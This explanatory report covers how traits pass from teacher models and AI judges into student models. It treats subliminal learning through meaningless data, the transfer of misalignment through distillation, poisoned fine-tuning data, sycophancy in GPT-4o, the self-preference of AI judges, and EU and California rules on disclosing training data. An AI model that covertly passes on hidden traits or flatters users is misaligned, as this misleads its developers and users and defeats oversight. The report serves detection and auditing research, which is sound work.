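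Feng and colleagues suggest that a model with many free weights and few examples can memorise the lists one by one, while a more constrained model, or one with too many lists to memorise, must find a simple change that accounts for all of them, such as adopting the teacher's preference. Penalising large weights in a high-rank student also increased transfer, which supports this explanation. Their figures come from the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each case, so they reflect how much transfer is possible more than how much is typical.

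In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer under full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter model. They used plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought couldn't produce the effect. Transfer therefore doesn't require LoRA, but LoRA makes it much easier with the roughly 10,000 examples most experiments use. A small LoRA experiment could show more transfer than full fine-tuning on the same data would produce, while a small full fine-tuning run could miss an effect that appears with more data.

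Nief and colleagues also found that the Qwen student named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time with the system prompt it had trained with, but 12.9 per cent of the time without it. Investigators should therefore test a student under the system prompt used in training, as well as under others.

### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed its preferences to a copy of the same model but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the only different models that passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, limits the effect to "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

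Two later studies also found weaker effects between different models. In June 2026, Blank and colleagues took steering vectors from Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo 3 7B and tested whether each vector helped its own model predict text that the other model had written under a trait prompt. The vectors helped less reliably than they did with a model's own text, and Olmo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a better-trained Qwen teacher could pass on the skill of counting letters through unrelated answers, which raised the accuracy of a student built on the same model by up to 32.5 percentage points. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control.

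Tang and colleagues looked for much smaller effects. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, including versions that differ only in their starting weights or the order of their pretraining data. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, tried many training settings, and measured the probability that each student gave to the animal's name as the next word. In the table, a run counts as successful if the student gave the name a higher probability than any control student did.

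| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

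Transfer succeeded more often than chance would predict in every row, so it doesn't require shared starting weights, a shared corpus or a shared architecture. But it was usually far weaker between different models. The strongest results between Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined. The OLMo results are more convincing because training barely affected that ability.

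Earlier studies counted sampled answers from a few runs, so they could easily have missed gains this small. The signal may also be simpler in small models. Tang and colleagues replaced each teacher's lists with random numbers, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. In larger chat models, Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. A bias towards certain numbers may be easier for a different model to pick up than a pattern in their order.

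*On-policy distillation* gives the student more information than text alone does. The student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models with this method. However, the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. In a related version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss left almost no transfer from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that harmful behaviour also passes through on-policy distillation, and that filtering out 15 to 20 per cent of the samples didn't prevent it.

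Results differ again for ordinary text. In experiments on *phantom transfer*, a teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions, and an AI judge removes answers that hint at it. Students from other model families can still acquire the preference. Feng and colleagues note that people and AI judges can often identify it by reading the remaining answers, which suggests that the data contains faint clues with an ordinary meaning that any model could learn from. In the open replication of Google DeepMind's work, the habits that passed between model families after filtering probably spread the same way.

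An investigator can expect traits to transfer strongly through meaningless data between copies of the same model, but weakly and unreliably between different models. If a trait passes strongly to a different model, faint clues in the text are a more likely cause than a hidden numerical signal.

### Several generations of students

A student can become the next model's teacher. In September 2026, Vo and colleagues tested how long a trait lasts in such a chain. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and followed each through ten generations. Each student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained with LoRA on filtered numbers generated by its predecessor.

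The three original teachers mentioned owls in every answer about choosing an animal. The share fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation of students and 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The untrained model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers. The internal signal faded more slowly, and in one late layer the tenth generation's activations were still shifted more than half as far in the owl direction as the original teachers'.

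When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students didn't mention owls once in 180 answers. Their activations still leaned towards owls on every question. The researchers then took the difference between each student's activations and the original model's, and added it to the original model. With this addition and no system prompt, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of answers. The students had kept the trait but expressed it only in a familiar context.

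These rates come from three chains, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because an unusually large share of the teacher's replies passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, that share ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent, even though all eight mentioned owls in every answer. One chain failed at the start because its teacher wrote mostly words, which left few lists to train on. All the students started from the same base model, so the results don't show what happens when a company pretrains a new base model between generations.

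These traits are hard to trace because the original source may be many models back. An investigator who tested only the immediate teacher, without its usual system prompt, could find no sign of the trait and wrongly rule that teacher out.

### Why the teacher's identity matters

Cloud and colleagues looked for the hidden traits in their data by using AI classifiers and by reading many examples themselves, but neither method worked reliably. Reading a teacher's demonstrations therefore can't rule out that they pass on hidden traits, however harmless they look. The source label should record the teacher's exact version, its base model and, ideally, its own teachers.

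Even when reading the data reveals nothing, researchers can test whether it passes on a trait by training a student model on it. Ideally, they compare that student with one trained on data from a control teacher made from the same base model as the suspect teacher. Training another student, from an unrelated base model, on the suspect data helps show how the trait is passed on. If only the student that shares the teacher's base model acquires the trait, the data probably carries a hidden signal. If both students acquire it, the text probably contains readable clues.

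The investigator should also measure traits besides the suspected one, because a test for that trait alone could miss a real change. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher told to love emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". Across 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3 per cent. But each test had 29 competing traits, so the teacher's trait would have come first only one time in 30 by chance, and it came first about a quarter of the time.

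A trait can even arise without a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on uniformly random numbers and shifted their favourite animal by choosing which numbers counted towards the loss. This preliminary work is another reason to record who or what filtered the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that examples with little effect on their own can pass on a trait when mixed with other data, so checking each dataset separately isn't enough.

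### Looking for a trait nobody has guessed

Most tests for a hidden trait require the investigator to name the trait first. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method without this requirement, called STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles). A suspect teacher model writes several datasets on different tasks, such as number lists, news summaries and mathematics. The investigator fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and records how the weights change. The skills the model learns should vary from task to task, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in much the same way each time.

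Let m be the average weight change and S the matrix that records how the changes vary and covary across datasets. The estimated trait direction is

u = S⁻¹m / ‖S⁻¹m‖

When the trait and the skills vary independently, this amounts to dividing the average change in each direction by its variance. In an invented example, three datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 along the trait direction and by 4, 4 and 7 along a skill direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill. But the variances are about 0.0067 and 2, so dividing gives 150 for the trait and 2.5 for the skill, and the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

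To find out what the direction means, the investigator changes the student's weights along it by increasing amounts and reads its answers. Egan and colleagues found that a moderate change removed the animal preference with little effect on the student's task performance. A much larger change made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which revealed the trait to someone who hadn't guessed it. They tested ten tasks, each time estimating the direction from nine and applying it to the tenth.

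The method always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait. A harmless habit that appears in every dataset, such as a way of formatting answers, might also produce a consistent change, so running the method on a control teacher would be sensible. The method also needs several datasets from one teacher and a student with the same base model as that teacher. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 LoRA, and used the same trait prompt for every task. A trait that appears only in certain situations may not produce the consistent change that the method assumes.

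Other methods need only the student's weights, or the student and its base model. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, introduce a *weight lens* that identified the trait of nearly every student they tested from that student's weights alone. Madl scans for words whose probability has risen abnormally compared with the base model. This detected single-word preferences almost perfectly, but four different audits by Madl missed sycophancy. Students trained on a sycophantic teacher's probabilities acquired about 63 per cent of its sycophancy, even though words of agreement and correction didn't count towards the loss.

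Madl's training prompts contained claims for the student to agree or disagree with, so this wasn't transfer through unrelated data. But neutrality on immigration is more like sycophancy than a favourite animal, because it depends on the question and no single word reveals it. A clean scan therefore isn't evidence that a student has inherited no such value.

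## Separating the preferences of human raters from those of AI judges

An AI judge's influence is even harder to find by reading the training data than a teacher's hidden trait, because the judge writes none of the data. If the judge keeps choosing neutral answers on immigration, for example, the student will become more neutral. To find out whose preferences the student learned, an investigator has to replace the ratings, because if only the teacher's answers are replaced, the same judge will choose between the new ones.

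### Four contributors to a preference

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(x) × Pr(y₁, y₂ | x) × Pr(y₁ preferred | x, y₁, y₂)

Someone writes a prompt x, one or more models write the responses y₁ and y₂, and a rater picks one of them.

The source of the responses limits which preferences any rater can express. Raters can't reward neutrality, for example, when the two responses express nearly the same values. PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone, style and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and those answers differ in content, such as whether they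 raise environmental issues.

The rater makes the choice, and the author of the rubric tells the rater what to look for. Human raters often get a rubric no more detailed than "avoid harmfulness". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that such a principle encodes hardly any of the designer's preferences, so the choice depends almost entirely on the rater.

The fourth contributor is the reward model, if the developer uses one, because it must generalise from the ratings to responses that nobody rated. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preferences. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the model based on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions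 of "Freedom". The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, and they traced it to the pretrained models.

A shared reward model can also hide a difference between raters. Murthy and colleagues compared HH-RLHF, which people judged, with UltraFeedback, which an AI judged, but their PPO runs used the same ready-made reward model, ArmoRM, for both. The original ratings affected those runs only before PPO, when they determined which responses the model imitated.

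### The relabelling test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers y₁ with the probability that a model does. A relabelling test makes that replacement and keeps everything else fixed:

1. Collect pairs of responses that differ in the disposition under study.
2. Have people label every pair, then have the AI judge label the same pairs under the same rubric. Vary the order of the two responses, since many judges favour a position.
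3. Study the pairs on which the labels disagree.
4. Train two copies of one starting model on the same pairs, with the same settings and several random seeds, so that only the labels differ.
5. Measure the disposition in both, using new questions and a classifier unrelated to the judge.

DPO suits the fourth step because it needs no separate reward model. A developer who does use a reward model should build both versions from the same base model.

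At least two people should label each pair, because human raters also disagree with each other. Banerjee and colleagues had two people and an AI judge compare the same 50 pairs of responses for each of two tasks. On helpfulness, the two people agreed with each other on 80 per cent of comparisons, and the judge agreed with one on 72 per cent and the other on 76 per cent. On summaries, the two people agreed on only 60 per cent, and the judge agreed with one on 78 per cent and the other on 66 per cent. A judge can therefore agree with people about as often as they agree with each other. But when it disagrees with them, it could nearly always favour the same kind of response, and agreement rates alone wouldn't reveal this.

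Movva and colleagues use a regression that suits the third step:

Pr(y₁ preferred) = σ(a + bz + cℓ)

Here z is how much more neutral y₁ is than y₂, and ℓ is how much longer it is. The investigator fits the formula once to the people's labels and once to the judge's, then compares the two values of b. If the formula left out ℓ, a judge that merely favors long answers could appear to favor neutral ones.

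### A case with 1,000 pairs

Suppose each of 1,000 pairs contains a neutral answer and a one-sided answer to a political question. Human raters prefer the neutral answer in 520 pairs, and the AI judge prefers it in 710.

| | Judge prefers neutral | Judge prefers one-sided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer neutral | 430 | 90 | 520 |
| People prefer one-sided | 280 | 200 | 480 |
| Total | 710 | 290 | 1,000 |

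The two sets of labels differ on 370 pairs. If the differences were noise, the judge would have chosen the neutral answer in about 185 of them, but it did so in 280. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 19-point difference is about 15 to 23 points, so this judge does choose neutral answers more often than these people do on pairs like these. The people chose the neutral answer 52 per cent of the time, with an interval from 49 to 55, which is compatible with no preference.

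The 19 points don't predict how far apart the two trained models will be. If DPO reached its exact optimum, and all neutral answers were alike, training would multiply the odds of a neutral answer by

[p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

where p is the share of pairs in which the rater preferred the neutral answer and β is the constant in the DPO loss. Take a starting model that is neutral half the time. With β = 1, the two students would be neutral 52 and 71 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the value Banerjee and colleagues used, the people's labels would give 69 per cent and the judge's more than 99.9. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and a strict penalty for moving away from the starting model can leave the stance almost unchanged, as it did in several of Bhatia and colleagues' PPO runs.

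The responses in the pairs may also be unlike those the student writes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that whether training increases or reduces a behaviour depends, to a first approximation, on whether the starting model's responses with that behaviour receive a higher average reward than its other responses. For training to make the student more neutral, then, its neutral answers have to receive a higher average reward than its other answers. A judge might prefer other models' polished neutral answers and still give low scores to the student's clumsy ones, in which case the label gap and the behaviour gap could have opposite signs.

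The totals also don't show whether people share a mild preference. Half the raters might choose the neutral answer 90 per cent of the time and the other half 14 per cent, which also averages 52. In Community Alignment, raters on average strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of them preferred paragraphs. The test also can't identify the source of the judge's preference for neutrality, which may have been an earlier set of human raters.

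### What human ratings reward

Movva and colleagues searched existing datasets for the preferences that people express, without deciding in advance which ones to look for. They converted each response in a pair to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then expressed each difference using 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described the features in words, and the regression above estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of winning. These few features recovered 67 per cent of the predictive signal of a full reward model.

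PRISM's raters favoured a neutral tone, which raised a response's win rate by 9 points, and disliked definitive opinions, which lowered it by 8. But declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowered the win rate by 14. Bhatia and colleagues counted both refusals and balanced accounts as neutral, and most of the neutral WildChat answers they sampled were refusals. If people generally share the preferences of PRISM's raters, they would have rewarded the balanced accounts and voted against the refusals. An investigator testing neutrality should therefore label the two separately.

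Datasets of human preferences also contradict each other. In HH-RLHF, responses that engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing had a 14-point disadvantage. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusals had a 31-point disadvantage, the largest effect in that dataset, and the winning response was often unsafe. Reddit users rewarded jokes that HH-RLHF's crowd workers marked down. The label "human preferences" identifies a source only if it also specifies which people were choosing and in what setting.

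A strong preference in the ratings may not reflect a value. Responses in Community Alignment that mentioned environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A student model could still learn from these ratings to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

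Movva and colleagues also ran something close to a relabelling test. They took LMArena pairs in which people had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and reversed up to 1,000 of the labels, much as Goodfire did with Olmo 2's pairs. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the safe answer in 8.9 per cent of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Trained with the reversed labels, it scored 46.2 per cent, and its other scores barely changed. Since the prompts and responses stayed the same, the labels must have caused the difference. But the researchers chose which labels to reverse, so the experiment doesn't show what an AI judge would have preferred. They also didn't train a chatbot with the reward model.

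### Flattery and user ratings

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) tentatively traces GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 to an update that combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. This is more cautious than the usual account, which is that users' thumbs-up ratings caused the flattery.

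If this is right, the flattery came from an interaction between rewards, and its size depended on how much weight each one had. Measuring how much each change contributed would require retraining the model with one change removed at a time, which OpenAI doesn't report doing. The role it gives to user ratings is still plausible, because the person giving a thumbs-up is also the person being flattered. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views.

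Asking more people whether they liked the model didn't catch its sycophancy. A small group of users tried it before the release and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

### What AI judges prefer

AI judges seem to share some preferences that people lack. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while people chose them 36 per cent of the time.

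Żatuchin then tested whether each model favoured its own writing beyond this shared preference. The analysis accounted for some models writing more attractive text and others having a stronger general preference for model-written text. After these adjustments, models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points across products, scientific abstracts and film summaries, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the answer, but the underlying counts are public.

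A preference that AI judges share is harder to trace than a judge's preference for its own outputs. An investigator who replaces one judge with another that has the same preference may see no change and wrongly conclude that the judge didn't matter. Only labels from people would reveal the shared preference.

Other experiments do find *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on requirements that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. When a response broke a requirement, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias on these requirements but did not remove it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective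 criteria, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points.

Some apparent self-preference is confusion, since a judge that gets a question wrong is also likely to struggle when grading answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared each judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for equally wrong answers by another model. Only 51 per cent of the earlier findings they checked remained statistically significant. The bias also varies between judges. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and found that more capable judges weren't reliably fairer. By Żatuchin's count of their results, eight judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

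### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a student because a related model taught it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *preference leakage* in their paper of the same name. In their main experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had both teachers judge the two students against each other.

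The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a proportion of that average. If GPT-4o gave its student 60 per cent of the wins and Gemini gave the same student 40, the score would be (60 − 50) / 50, or 20 per cent. The actual score, averaged over both students, was 23.6 per cent. It fell to 8.9 per cent when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, close relatives of the teachers, judged instead. Leakage doesn't occur with every pair of teachers, since the score was about zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

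Li and colleagues also tested using the two models only as judges in training. They first fine-tuned the student on human-written answers, then used DPO on pairs that GPT-4o or Gemini had labelled. Leakage fell to 5.2 per cent, which suggests that a judge influences a student much less than a teacher does. The evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of judges, and a condition with no training scored −2.7 per cent, so a few points may be noise.

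Much of the leakage concerns style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their stylistic habits, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. A judge's bias toward its student is therefore weak evidence that the two share political or moral values. The bias is still a good reason to exclude the labelling judge and related models from the final measurement in a relabelling test.

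### Human and synthetic data at equal cost

Banerjee and colleagues compared preference data from people and from models at equal cost. They priced a human preference pair at $1.30, while a synthetic pair for helpfulness cost about one cent, so $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or nearly 100,000 synthetic ones. At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as any human dataset on helpfulness. The best human dataset overtook it for two of the three base models when the researchers spent $13,000. On summarising, the human data never matched the synthetic data.

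This comparison can't show whose preferences the students learned, because the prompts, the responses and the number of examples changed along with the labels. The human datasets also differed from each other. One used Reddit votes instead of trained annotators, and training on it made every model worse. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, also decided which students won. If AI judges have similar preferences, it may have favoured students trained on another AI judge's choices. The judge's agreement with two people is some reassurance, but they checked only 50 comparisons for each task and had helped write the study. Someone could isolate the effect of the labels by paying people to label a few thousand of the synthetic pairs, then training students on each set of labels.

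### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the fullest public account of tracing a commercial model's habit to a reward. After GPT-5.1 appeared in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT's other responses.

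The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explains some of this. To explain the rest, OpenAI took responses written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the responses with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI then traced the habit through training and into the data for the next model.

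| Link in the explanation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The habit was strongest in the Nerdy personality | Counts of mentions in ChatGPT responses | Measured |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Scores for responses to the same task | Measured |
| The reward made the habit grow | Mentions rose during training with this reward | Inferred |
| The habit spread from Nerdy to other responses | Mentions rose in nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | Rise measured, cause inferred |
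| Creature words entered GPT-5.5's SFT data | A search found many examples | Measured |
| Those examples passed the habit to GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did | Inferred |

The explanation is convincing, mainly because the reward was specific to an odd habit. But another change that made the model more playful overall could also have raised creature mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI reports no run without the reward, and none that kept the reward but removed the creature examples from the SFT data. Its fix removed both at once, so even if the next model stopped mentioning goblins, that wouldn't show which change mattered. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the stopgap instruction in OpenAI's coding tool against irrelevant mentions of creatures,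 including goblins, raccoons and pigeons.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy scores came from an AI judge or from a reward model trained on people's choices. The case shows how a reward can spread a habit that nobody requested, but not whether the preference came from people or a model. An investigator who examined only GPT-5.5 would have found the goblins in its SFT data and might have blamed whichever model wrote those examples, without tracing the habit back to the reward.

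### Whether a constitution is a human source

When people write a constitution and a model applies it, the resulting values can reasonably be called human, because people chose the principles and can amend them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this kind of AI feedback as grounded in rules that humans wrote. A detailed constitution may even convey more of its writers' intentions than thousands of ratings by strangers who were told only to avoid harm.

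The case against attributing an AI judge's preferences to the humans who wrote its principles is that principles don't determine which response to prefer in a particular pair. A principle requiring balance on contested questions doesn't specify whether a balanced answer may end with a tentative conclusion. The judge decides this for every pair it labels, and another model given the same principle might decide differently. Even the principles may not be entirely human. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a model reads people's preferences and writes the principles that seem to explain them.

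How much of a value comes from the text and how much from the judge is something a developer can measure, by having two judges apply two versions of the constitution to the same pairs. In this invented example, the numbers are neutral choices out of 1,000:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution asks for neutrality | 710 | 590 |
| Sentence about neutrality removed | 560 | 440 |

The sentence adds 15 percentage points whichever judge applies it. Those points come from people in the sense that matters here, since people could remove them by editing the text. Choosing Judge A over Judge B adds another 12 points, which no one wrote down. The people who wrote the constitution could then label the same pairs themselves. If they chose the neutral answer 580 times, Judge B would be applying the sentence about as strictly as they intended, and Judge A would be choosing the neutral answer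 130 more times than they did.

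## What developers publish about their data and what the law requires

Only OpenAI could have traced the goblins, because only OpenAI had the reward scores and the training data. An outsider who wants to know which people and models shaped a chatbot has to start with what its developer publishes. Most of these records are written to address copyright, privacy or safety, and they mention teachers and judges only in passing, if at all.

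### Cards, tags and inventories

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a *datasheet* explaining who made it, how and why. A complete datasheet would record who wrote the examples and who labelled them. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues soon proposed a similar document for models, the *model card*. Companies adopted model cards, and later the much longer *system cards*, but use both mostly to report test results. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential information about the model.

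Developers typically describe their training data in a short paragraph. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a 2026 system card, describes "a proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. On its transparency website, Anthropic says "other models" generated the synthetic data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These could be earlier versions of Claude or a competitor's models. The 2025 card for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, mentioned paid contractors and data-labelling services, but the Sonnet 5.5 entry doesn't. An outsider can learn from these paragraphs that both people and models contributed to Claude, but not which ones or at which stage.

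Open models usually come with more clues. On Hugging Face, the website where most developers share them, a model's page can have tags for its base model and its datasets, and a dataset's page can have tags for whether people or machines wrote the text and the labels. The base-model tag shows whose weights the developer started from, which matters for subliminal learning. There is no standard tag for a teacher, so an investigator has to check whether the page for each tagged dataset names the model that wrote it. Uploaders fill in these tags voluntarily.

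A licence can also indicate which teacher model was used. Alpaca's licence allows only non-commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to build competing models. But licence tags are unreliable. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, checked more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites left out the licence for more than two-thirds of them and often gave the wrong one for the rest.

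Developers can release a model's weights without publishing any of this information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

An *AI bill of materials* is an inventory of an AI system's parts, modelled on the lists that software companies keep to track vulnerable code. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have entries for models and their training data. A company could list a teacher model in either format, but neither requires it.

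Provenance marks stay with the text or image itself. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. OpenAI's marks now cover audio, and the company says it will extend them to text later. Reliable marks in text would mainly help developers, who could use them to fill in the source labels for their own data, because outsiders can't check unpublished data for marks.

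### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act imposes the strictest duty to disclose training data publicly. Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider of any general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the model's training content, using an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies this requirement to every stage of training, from pretraining to alignment.

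Section 2.5 of the template covers synthetic data, including data for distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The developer must name any general-purpose model on the market that generated the data and link to its summary, if one exists. For other models, including the developer's own unreleased ones, a general description is enough.

A developer that used GPT-4.1 to generate fine-tuning answers would therefore have to name that model. In principle, an outsider could then trace a student model to its teacher, and to the teacher's own teachers.

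It is less clear whether developers must name AI judges. The introduction to the section lists AI feedback as an example of training on another model's outputs, which suggests that they must. But the field is for models "used to generate the synthetic data", and a developer could argue that a judge generates only scores. The first reading seems better to me, since the mention of AI feedback would otherwise have little purpose.

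The template requires less detail about human raters. The developer describes them in its own words in a section for other sources, and doesn't have to give the number of raters, their countries or the guidelines they followed.

The template also allows some teacher models to go unreported. If synthetic data comes from a dataset that anyone can download, the developer reports it in the section on public datasets, which has no field for a teacher. The developer must name only "large" datasets there, meaning those that exceed 3 per cent of all the public data of the same type used in training. For a model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 177 billion tokens. WildChat has about 2.5 million turns, so even at 1,000 tokens a turn it would contain only 2.5 billion. A model could therefore learn its neutrality on immigration from GPT-3.5's answers in WildChat,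 and the developer could lawfully publish a summary that doesn't mention WildChat or GPT-3.5.

A second exemption covers models that "clean or enrich" data. An automatic filter that decides which human writing to keep would fall under it, and a developer might claim it for a model that rewrites web pages. The template also doesn't require the exact mix of sources, so a teacher model that generated a hundred examples looks the same as one that generated a million.

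The duty began on 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market by that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Later amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but Gao confirms that enforcement for general-purpose models started on time. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Anyone may file a complaint, including an outsider who can't find a teacher model's name.

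### The documentation form

Regulators can learn more than the public because the Act also requires technical documentation. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that this must cover the data's type and provenance and how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose transparency chapter Oliver and Bommasani (2025) led, provides a standard form for the documentation.

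The provenance of synthetic data would naturally include the model that generated it, but none of the information in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* goes to the public. Companies that build on the model automatically receive the items marked for them, while the AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only if the AI Office requests them.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from this documentation unless they pose what it calls systemic risk, but they still need the public summary, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*.

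### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, covering twelve topics. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) lists the presence of synthetic data as one of these topics. A developer can therefore comply by stating that it used synthetic data, without naming the model that wrote it. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or operating aircraft, and defence systems supplied only to the federal government.

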